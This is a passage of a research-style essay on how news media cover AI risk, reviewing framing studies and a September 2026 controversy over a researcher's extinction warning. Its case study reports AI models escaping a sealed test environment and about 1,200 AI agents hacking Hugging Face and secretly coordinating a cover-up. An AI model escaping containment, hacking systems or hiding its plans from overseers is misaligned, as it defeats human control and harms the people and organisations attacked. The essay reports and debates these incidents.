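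Most of the recent studies allow several frames per article, as Schiff did with the *New York Times*. This is a sensible way to find out whether a subject came up, but it is less useful for finding out whether one subject displaced another, because an article that mentions bias in one sentence at the end counts as much as a six-month investigation of it.

### Business news before ChatGPT

Early studies found that AI coverage was mainly business news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study led by J. Scott Brennen, analysed eight months of British coverage in six outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Twelve percent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's summary of the findings, *UK media coverage of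 artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Journalists presented AI products as solutions to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and seldom asked whether something other than AI might work better.

Brennen's team thought that the business frame in 2018 coverage made AI look like a private commercial matter and so undercut the role of public action. If so, that frame was crowding out nearly all regulation well before most journalists had written about extinction. But this is the team's interpretation of the articles, and they didn't measure any effect on readers or officials.

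Studies elsewhere mostly found the same. Nielsen describes a Canadian study and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors of 30 published studies. The Canadian study found that technology news was optimistic and included few critical voices, and the review found that coverage largely evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. The earlier work that Zai and colleagues summarise also found that progress and economics were the dominant frames, although the share of negative stories rose as coverage grew.

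The American elite press was already more sceptical just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles and less prominent in 37 percent. The *Journal* published nearly half the articles in the sample and most of those that stressed benefits. In both the *Times* and the *Post*, more articles stressed costs than benefits.

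The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the 208 articles, was that AI didn't work very well. A quarter of the articles brought up bias, marginalisation or inequality, and a fifth brought up surveillance or privacy. Only five mentioned fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Coverage of extinction was too rare in these three newspapers to crowd out other concerns in the year before ChatGPT.

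### Extinction and other harms

The most direct evidence on the distraction hypothesis comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, find the articles that described a negative effect of AI, list each effect and put it in a single category. An article with several effects could therefore count in several categories, and the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles:

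| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, financial instability, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
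| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Economic risks alone, which are part of the societal category, appeared in about 25 percent of these articles, roughly three and a half times as many as existential risks. Discrimination and privacy each appeared in more than 13 percent. Existential risks appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, under 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. Most of the articles in the full sample described no negative effect.

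A raw count can give a very different impression. In June 2023, a news database search described in a University of Nottingham blog post found more than 2,000 articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk". The number is large, but without the total number of AI articles we can't tell what share it was. The search may also have picked up articles in which the existential risk was climate change.

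Allaham and colleagues' figures are strong evidence against the claim that extinction has taken over AI coverage, but weaker evidence against the claim that it did so briefly. The study covers 34 months, and the argument over the pause letter and the extinction statement was concentrated in a few of them. If existential risk had appeared in 5 percent of articles in 31 of the months and in 30 percent in the other three, the average would still have been about 7 percent, assuming equal numbers of articles each month. Testing the distraction hypothesis would require at least monthly figures for each type of risk.

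GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Two of the researchers had classified 1,060 of the effects by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and the model put about 15 percent of these in a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the true cases (its recall). In some of these categories, the share of its finds that were correct (its precision) was in the low to mid 60s percent. With recall of 70 percent and precision of 62 percent, a model reports about 113 cases for every 100 real ones. Errors of this size wouldn't close the gap between existential and economic risks, but they make small differences between categories unreliable.

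The same test removed six of the twelve categories, including AI governance and "structure and power". The published ranking therefore leaves out stories about who controls AI, one of the subjects that critics of extinction talk most want journalists to cover.

Coverage varied somewhat by region and political leaning. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of European articles and 6.7 percent of North American ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent) and mentioned environmental harm much less often.

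### The same risk on the left and the right

Later in the year, the same three researchers published a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used similar methods on outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found 12,385 articles describing negative effects of AI. This time they took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories than with those in the first study.

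In the American articles, the largest category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 37.3 percent, followed by malicious use, at 31.1 percent. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" came to 20.0 percent. That category includes extinction risk, but also chatbots with flimsy safeguards and systems that don't work well, so its share can't be compared directly with the earlier study's figure for extinction risk in North America, which was about a third as large. The stories in right-leaning outlets tended to be about catastrophe, and those in left-leaning outlets about unreliable products.

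The category of discrimination and toxicity is an even clearer example of how a category can mislead, because it combines different complaints about bias. It appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia might bias it against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that a facial recognition error had led to the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant.

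The study counts both kinds of story as coverage of one risk. Readers of either kind might support a law against biased AI, but they would probably want very different laws. A legislator who had read only the first kind might try to limit content moderation, while one who had read only the second might try to limit police use of facial recognition.

Its right-leaning sample was small, at under 6 percent of about 7,900 American articles. Like the earlier study, it also misses most paywalled coverage, which matters if papers such as the *New York Times* influence Congress.

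### Caution in North America

Piper and Pearman compared 12 English-language outlets, including those newspapers, from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their sample runs from January 2022 to September 2024 and has 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others for comparison. They asked two language models for the moral of each story, rather than looking for risks, and then reduced each moral to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "privacy", "fairness" and "safety" marked a caution narrative, and words such as "growth", "progress" and "opportunity" marked an innovation narrative. A story could have both or neither, and about half the articles had at least one.

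North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to have a cautionary moral. A negative tone was also more common in North American AI articles, at 33.1 percent compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. But it was even more common in North American articles that weren't about AI, at 40.8 percent. This suggests that American and Canadian newspapers cover most subjects negatively and, if anything, cover AI slightly less negatively. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

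It's not clear how much that adjustment shows. The tone prompts in Piper and Pearman's appendix ask how a story represents AI. A story that represents AI negatively will very often have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for tone also adjusts for much of the moral, almost by definition. The prompts would also be odd questions to ask about 4,000 articles chosen because AI wasn't their subject. The comparison between regions is more reliable, and it held up when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn.

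In the argument over panic, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors could cite the study's finding that the North American press was unusually cautious. Their opponents could reply that two-thirds of its AI stories weren't negative, and that "caution" covers privacy and fairness as well as catastrophe. Piper and Pearman don't report what share of stories concerned extinction or rivalry with China, although "competitiveness" was a less typical moral in North America than in the other regions.

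Elsewhere, the business frame seems to have remained common after ChatGPT's release. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues analysed 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream outlets around the world, from January 2022 to July 2025. The economic frame was among the most common. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and fewer than 30 percent of articles were negative. In Brazil, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), new features, product launches and corporate news received more attention than subjects such as elections and health care.

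Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also used software to group articles by topic in the busiest months. The topics they list for May and June 2023 include Nvidia's share price, talks on AI rules among the G7 group of large economies, and the European Parliament's position on the AI Act. The extinction statement of 30 May isn't among them, but the list is incomplete. The English part of the collection also includes only articles that use a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the title or opening lines. Many reports on the statement probably said only "AI" there, so they would have been left out.

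João Magalhães and Rik Smit's more interpretive study is harder to compare with these because the account of it in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* gives no percentages. They examined the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three often treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Their findings would explain how a newspaper could criticize AI and still narrow the range of policies, because if AI is unavoidable, governments can only manage it.

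### Who gets quoted

The people journalists quote affect which problems and remedies come up. In Brennen's British study, a third of the sources came from industry, about six times as many as from government, and around 17 percent were academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* later took the academic figure as its starting point.

Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American papers. Of their 208 articles, 155 cited somebody from a company and 134 cited an outside expert. Only 35 cited a politician or government official, and eight cited an activist. The study also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion, counting university researchers who were developing it as having one. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake, and in 12 percent of those that cited nobody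 with a stake.

That is a very large difference, but the quotations may not have caused it. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. The choice of story would then explain both the sources and the tone. Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. Among *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

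Zai and colleagues' two methods disagreed even more about speakers than about frames:

| Speaker | Coded by hand | Coded by computer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The computer looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so it counted "Biden met the executives" as Biden having a voice. The human coders recorded who had made the point, and their figures seem much more believable here. By their count, journalists are the main source of frames. Business accounts for about 36 percent of the rest, scientists for 31 percent and politicians for under 9 percent.

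The shortage of politicians may affect which policies readers hear about. With both methods, the public accountability frame, which includes regulation, was more likely to appear when politicians did. Executives can talk about regulation too, but will often favour a particular version of it. Magalhães makes a related complaint that newspapers should have given more room to activists who call for "radical resistance" to the way companies are introducing AI. He may be right that such people rarely appear. The eight articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample fit this, although they come from a single year and from different newspapers, apart from the *Times*.

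### Whether one frame dominates

Researchers have measured some of the disputed frames much better than others:

| Study | Extinction risk | Present harms | Innovation | Race with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues, 2020–2022 | Combined with utopian claims | Split between several frames | Progress frame, 35.5% of frames, including some criticism | Combined with economics |
| Vicsek and colleagues, 2021–2022 | A few of 208 articles | Bias and inequality 25%, surveillance or privacy 20% | Benefits dominant in 46% | Not reported |
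| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries, 2022–2024 | 7.2% of articles with negative effects | Societal 50.6%, legal and rights-related 32.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Allaham and colleagues, US articles, 2022–2024 | Combined with other safety failures, 20.0% | Socioeconomic and environmental 37.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Piper and Pearman, 2022–2024 | Combined with other caution | Combined with other caution | Less typical of North America | Not reported |
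| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, 2022–2025 | Not reported | Not reported separately | Economic frame among the most common | Global competition a main topic, no share given |

The evidence for dominance is strongest for the innovation frame. It was the most common frame in most of the countries studied before ChatGPT, and worldwide coverage of generative AI was still mainly positive and economic in mid-2025. The exceptions are some American newspapers, where critical stories were at least as common as favourable ones. Stories about present or near-term harms far outnumbered those about extinction in every sample where researchers counted the two separately.

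Apart from Schiff's generous keyword count for the *New York Times*, these studies contain very little about the race with China. This gap matters because recent American policy fits the race claim best. None of the samples runs past July 2025, so they can't show whether the balance changed when talk of extinction returned in the autumn of 2026.

A count of articles also ignores prominence. The extinction statement was on front pages and came from famous people. One such story may reach more readers, and more senators, than 20 reports on hiring software. So extinction could be rare among the articles counted and still be what most people remember, but checking this requires evidence about readers.

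### Risks and policies

A table of the risks newspapers mention can show that job loss appears more often than extinction, but it can't show how newspapers cover policies, such as whether they mention liability more than licensing, or whether they explain either.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues sorted articles into 14 frames, one of which was "policy prescription and evaluation". This frame was among the most common, especially in outlets from EU countries, and it appeared often in May 2023, when the European Parliament was settling its position on the AI Act. A good deal of European coverage was therefore about regulation in the same spring as the pause letter and the extinction statement, which doesn't fit well with the idea that talk of doom drives regulation out of the news. However, the frame could apply to any subject, from farming to defence, and it doesn't distinguish between policy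 measures or between articles for and against the AI Act.

Vicsek and colleagues found concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27 percent of the articles they studied, but counted them as a single category. Zai and colleagues' public accountability frame includes calls for both better digital education and new laws. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* does follow a specific policy through the Spanish press from 2020 to 2024, but because it covers only one law, it can't show which alternatives that law displaced.

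To study whether one framing crowds out others, researchers need a codebook with an entry for each policy option. It should also record who proposed the option, whether the article supported it and how much space it got. In a hypothetical news story, a senator warns that AI could wipe out humanity and calls for outside audits and stricter liability, while a trade group replies that licensing would help China. A study of risks would classify the story as being about extinction, while a study of policies would record support for audits, support for liability and opposition to licensing. The first study would add the story to the evidence that extinction is crowding out other subjects, even though the story presented two ordinary regulatory proposals.

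## Which policies were heard in the September 2026 debate on slowing AI?

In September 2026, a researcher's warning about extinction reached a far bigger audience than earlier ones had, and much of the argument that followed was about one policy, slowing AI down. That month is too recent for the content analyses to include, but its coverage should be a good place to check whether talk of extinction drives other policies out of the news.

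### From the July letter to the president's reply

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This was a weaker request than a pause, and much weaker than a ban. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed testing environment.

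*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, recounts more incidents that came out over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Independent investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned both the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their agents.

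On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a seven-post thread, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt.

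Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 percent. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development that month, but calling for an industry to slow down is compatible with carrying on until everyone else agrees to slow down.

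Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", a remark that proposed no remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders was working to introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The debate on "slowing AI" therefore covered several policies, and someone could support one and oppose the others.

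President Trump dismissed the warnings on Truth Social. The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complains that Trump deliberately conflated predictions of extinction, which Bode considers false, with concerns he considers valid, such as pollution and harm to workers. If Bode is right, talk of extinction made it easier for Trump to dismiss the other concerns too. Counting articles wouldn't reveal that kind of crowding out. But the administration had been resisting AI regulation long before Coxon resigned, so Trump might have dismissed those concerns anyway.

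Coxon responded warmly, telling Fox News that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China and agreeing with him that people had exaggerated predictions of climate disaster. Bode quotes the interview as a reason to distrust Coxon. But Coxon also used it to propose an international agreement to a conservative audience that probably hears few such proposals.

### Why this warning travelled further

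Coxon's argument wasn't new. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Other researchers have since resigned with public warnings, and Lichtenberg compares how many views their posts received:

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
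| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, 28 times as many as Leike. The counts cover different lengths of time, and views aren't the same as readers, but the gap is too large to depend on these details. It is odd that a fairly junior researcher seems to have drawn more attention than a letter from 1,100 of his peers and several of their bosses.

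Lichtenberg's main explanation is that many people were already angry with AI companies when Coxon posted. Polls had turned against data centres in February and March, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

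This explanation reverses the distraction hypothesis, since it implies that anger about a present harm made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. It also means that limits on data centres had public support and some official backing before most people had heard of Coxon. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. He doesn't test either explanation, and both could be true.

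### The case against the coverage

Ten days before his piece on Trump and Fox News, Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that ad-funded outlets had whipped up hysteria, while words such as "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent. In the later piece, he argued that the industry had talked journalists into the panic. He thinks the doomsday story makes software look more powerful than it is, makes it easier to pass laws that protect large companies, and distracts the public from regulators that no longer work.

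A keyword search could test the claim about missing words, but Bode provides screenshots rather than counts. He also gets some important things wrong. He dismisses Coxon as having been at Anthropic for only four months, although Coxon had done similar work at OpenAI for most of the previous three years. And he treats the warning as a claim that software is becoming conscious. In the thread's opening posts, Coxon warns about what AI systems will soon be able to do, such as hack anything and acquire power and resources, and they wouldn't need to be conscious to do that.

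Bode makes a better point about regulators. He argues that the agencies meant to police large companies have stopped functioning. If he is right, a new law on audits or on AI in hiring would achieve little until those agencies were fixed. Fixing them isn't specific to AI, so a researcher working from a list of AI policies might overlook it. Bode also predicted that no AI regulation in the public interest would pass. He has been right about Congress so far, and the White House accord with AI companies later that month was voluntary.

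Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, makes a more careful version of the argument that the warnings are advertising. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argues that a sincere warning can still be good for business. He notes that such claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations (Anthropic's was reportedly $965 billion). That doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because investors might have valued Anthropic just as highly, or more highly, if nobody there had ever mentioned extinction.

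Seymour is less convincing on the summer's hacks. He argues that OpenAI had set its models hacking tasks, that they did what they were told, and that nothing went rogue. But according to Futrelle, the investigators found that the agents had built message boards without permission and used them to plan a cover-up, which is hard to describe as following instructions. These incompatible accounts appeared in two left-wing magazines, Futrelle's on 14 September and Seymour's in Jacobin on 16 September.

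Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". This objection differs from Bode's, and the Hugging Face case illustrates it. The investigators' report was 91 pages long, so a journalist could have checked whether Seymour or Futrelle had described the hack correctly. A reader who doesn't know whether the agents followed orders can't easily judge whether slowing AI down is a reasonable response.

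Another Irish Times columnist, Jennifer O'Connell (2026), blamed the people giving the warnings. In her December column, *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, she complained that none of them could point to specific projects or companies to shut down, or individuals to punish. That isn't quite fair to Coxon, who accused two companies by name in his first post. But a call to slow down leaves open who would have to slow down, by how much, and who would check.

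Many editors published the view that the warnings were a sales pitch. Serazio (2026) argued this in the business magazine Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, wrote in The Irish Times that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's desire for capital. In the British magazine Prospect, Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Seymour's essay also ran in Africa Is a Country and then on Truthdig. In its summary of the reprint, *Discipline and Punish* (2026), Truthdig accuses the industry of using the threat to misdirect both opposition and regulation.

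A keyword count would put all of these pieces under extinction risk, even though their writers were trying to discredit that frame. It would probably also count Seymour's essay three times. Some of the frame's apparent dominance in September therefore came from criticism of it.

Supporters of the warnings can answer the charge that the press exaggerated by citing Coxon, who wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for journalists and express more fear in private. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear. If they are right, September's coverage was roughly what the news warranted, and earlier coverage had been too calm. Critics who think the danger is imaginary will disagree, so the argument over whether there was too much coverage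 is mostly about how dangerous AI is, which a study of newspapers can't settle.

### Camps, factions and labels

Other critics were more concerned with how journalists described the people involved than with the amount of coverage. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, wants reporters to explain the ideology behind the warnings. Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, calls this ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says its followers want to use superintelligent AI to create new posthuman species and colonise the universe, but fear a "misaligned" superintelligence whose goals conflict with theirs. Torres thinks an "aligned" one would probably also mean the end of biological humans.

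This matters for policy because people who call for "pacing" AI may want different things. One may want a slowdown so that companies can build superintelligence safely later, while another may want it never to be built. A reporter who doesn't ask which they mean will make these look like one proposal. However, a person's ideology doesn't show that their warning is wrong, and some of Torres's history is too sweeping. Torres argues that every major AI company in the race to superintelligence emerged directly from this movement, which is hard to reconcile with Meta, which began as a social media company.

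Some journalists get training in these differences. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* adapts a talk he gave to incoming AI reporters about the worldviews behind the debate. His employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He discloses this and calls the funder a major player in the story, but Torres would presumably still prefer that someone more independent teach the reporters.

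Labels can obscure the policies people support as well as their motives. After the midterm elections in November, Politico called the winners "AI doomers" in a headline and credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" in the summary below it. The press critic Jeff Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, objected that these voters were opposing AI companies and data centres, and that the real doomers were technologists who warn of extinction while demanding control of the technology. He is right about the headline, because a child-safety advocate may want limits on what chatbots can do with minors, and calling her a doomer suggests that she wants to stop AI. His own definition is also tendentious, since it would count Amodei as a doomer but not a parent worried about chatbots.

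Some coverage presented more than two sides of the debate. On 26 September, NPR, the American public radio network, published McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the many competing voices and ideologies. The pictures at the top showed Amodei, Hinton, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, the populist Steve Bannon and the researcher Fei-Fei Li. A week earlier, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of On the Media, a public radio programme about the press, had examined the argument over AI's dangers.

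This kind of explainer goes back at least to June 2023, when Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) described three extremes: people trying to prevent doomsday, the AI critic Meredith Whittaker's firmly negative position, and Marc Andreessen's case for building as fast as possible. According to the article, the first group dominated the public narrative at the time.

A publication's political leaning was a poor guide to what it would print. On the left, Jacobin and Truthdig treated extinction as a distraction, while The Nation told readers to be afraid. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, took a middle position, arguing that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and that private companies shouldn't have so much power over it. Outside the left, *Will We All Go Together When We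 Go?* (Pinker, 2026), in Quillette, distinguished AI safety from AI doom, so that a reader could reject AI doom without giving up on AI safety.

### Policies in nine articles

The table below covers nine articles about the episode from publications with different politics. They are not a representative sample. The lists of policies may omit some that a long article mentions only in passing.

| Article | Type | Policies named | People quoted or featured |
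|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | News report | Coordinated slowdown, regulation, suspension until federal oversight exists | Coxon |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | Technology news | None in the headline or summary | Coxon, Hubinger |
| Lichtenberg, Fortune | Business press | Support for pacing, pause, treaty, ban on "out-of-control" models, limits on data centres | Coxon, Leike, Sharma, Hinton, Hubinger, Benton, Cruz, Sanders |
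| Futrelle, The Nation | Left-wing opinion | Aggressive regulation | Coxon, Hubinger, Cotra, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Bode, 14 September | Independent newsletter | Slowdown, as a proposal from executives he distrusts | Coxon, Hubinger, Altman, Musk |
| Seymour | Left-wing essay | Regulation, in Truthdig's summary | Coxon, Hubinger, Vinsel, Musk |
| Lennard | Opinion | Limits on data centres, ban on AI in classrooms | Altman, Amodei, Musk |
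| The Daily Wire | Conservative opinion | Cooperation between countries | Coxon |
| McQue, NPR | Explainer | None in the headline or summary | Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Bannon, Hinton, Li |

At least some journalists covered policy alongside the dramatic story about extinction. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) appeared on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post in California, and its summary already mentioned calls for a coordinated slowdown and efforts to suspend AI development until federal oversight was in place. Lichtenberg was mainly trying to explain why a post had gone viral, but also named five policies.

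The proposals were less varied than their number suggests. Most of the specific ones would stop AI development, slow it down or get countries to agree on limits. The exceptions concern data centres and classrooms. Liability, outside audits and transparency rules don't appear in the table. They may well appear further down in some of the articles, but writers didn't put them in headlines or summaries. This fits the two-camp claim, but it would also fit if people wrote about slowing down because Coxon, the company leaders and the 1,100 employees had just been talking about it.

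Coxon appears in seven of the nine articles, and current or former AI company staff appear in all nine. Only Lichtenberg's entry includes an elected politician. The American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied before ChatGPT also relied much more on company sources than on politicians, but most of those company sources weren't accusing their employers of endangering humanity. A codebook that records only whether a source comes from industry would put Coxon in the same category as a manager promoting a new chatbot, which would hide what was unusual about the September coverage.

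These articles can't show that talk of extinction reduced coverage of liability, because liability might have received just as little coverage without it.

One of the earlier resignations offers a possible comparison. Sharma gave a similar warning when he left the same company seven months before Coxon, but reached perhaps a hundredth of the audience. A researcher could count mentions of audits, liability and limits on particular uses in the same outlets for a few weeks before and after each resignation. If those mentions fell after Coxon's post but not after Sharma's, that would give the distraction hypothesis some support. The summer's hacks and the approaching midterms could also have changed what editors wanted, so the comparison couldn't establish the cause on its own. But it would at least show whether any shortage of liability stories began in September or earlier.

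## How is news coverage supposed to change mass opinion?

Coxon's thread has more than 100 million views, but view counts don't measure how it affected the people who read it. Coverage of extinction risk can reduce public support for audits or liability rules only if it changes what people think, or at least what they are willing to say. Social scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, mostly after studying elections, wars and pollution. They disagree about whether people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying more about extinction must mean worrying less about something else.

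| Theory | What news coverage changes | Is attention fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Which issues people consider important | Yes in the original method, which ranks issues |
| Priming | Which issues people use to judge leaders | Partly, since more weight on one issue leaves relatively less for the rest |
| Issue competition | Which issue worries people most | Yes, although one worry raised another in some of the data |
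| Competitive framing | Which arguments people weigh about a single policy | No |
| Spiral of silence | Which opinions people are willing to voice | No |
| Availability cascades | Which dangers seem likely, and which claims seem safe to repeat | No, and one scare can raise fear of similar dangers |
| Zaller's model | Which considerations come to mind when someone asks for an opinion | No, although new considerations can make old ones less likely to come up |

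### What people consider important

In agenda setting, prominence in the news makes an issue seem important to the public. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most to them, regardless of what the candidates were talking about. They also coded the political news in the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that served the town. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) compared the results on foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the emphasis each issue received in major news items and the emphasis voters gave it was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

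This figure is remarkably high, but it comes from five issues in one town in one autumn. Editors might have been following their readers' concerns, or both groups might have been reacting to the Vietnam War and the year's riots. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, also objects that correlating two rankings is too weak to establish a cause and discards information about the size of the gaps between issues.

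Rankings also make crowding out look inevitable, as shares of coverage do. If extinction overtakes bias as a public worry, bias drops a place even if as many people worry about it as before.

Later studies have mostly found the same relationship, but a weaker one. Wanta and Ghanem's 2007 meta-analysis of 90 studies found an average correlation of 0.53. The best evidence that coverage is the cause comes from an experiment with 48 mostly small American news outlets, which Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White describe in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). A few outlets at a time agreed to publish stories on a shared subject, such as immigration, in one of two weeks, chosen at random. Twitter posts about the subject rose by about a fifth on the first day. This suggests that coverage can draw attention to a subject, but not that it draws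 attention away from others, as a crowding-out claim requires.

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. With AI, the prominence of the issue and of one of its attributes can move in opposite directions. A wave of extinction stories might lift AI from the bottom of voters' national priorities to near the top, while bias shrinks as a share of what they associate with AI. More voters could still end up caring about biased software, because more of them care about AI.

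News coverage can also change the standards people use to judge politicians, an effect called priming. For *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder recruited residents of New Haven and Ann Arbor to watch television newscasts, some of which they had edited to add stories on a particular problem, such as weak national defences. Viewers randomly assigned to see the extra stories came to consider the problem more important, which is the agenda-setting effect. They also gave the president's record on that problem more weight when rating his overall performance.

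Suppose a voter gives the president 8 out of 10 on the economy and 3 out of 10 on AI. If the economy makes up 80 percent of her judgement and AI 20 percent, she rates him at 7.0. After a month of AI stories she weighs the two equally, and her rating falls to 5.5, although she hasn't changed her mind about either record. The same shift could happen within AI policy. If voters judge a president on how he handles catastrophic risks, he could neglect biased hiring software and lose little support.

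*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), by Gabriel Lenz, is the main challenge to priming. Lenz used surveys that followed the same people over several interviews. He found that in many apparent cases of priming, people had learned where their preferred candidate or party stood on an issue as it became prominent in a campaign, and had adopted that position. Priming would also predict a closer match between people's views on the issue and their vote, but in these cases the match grew closer because people changed their views. If Lenz is right, voters may mostly learn from a prominent AI debate what their own side thinks about AI.

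### Whether worries compete

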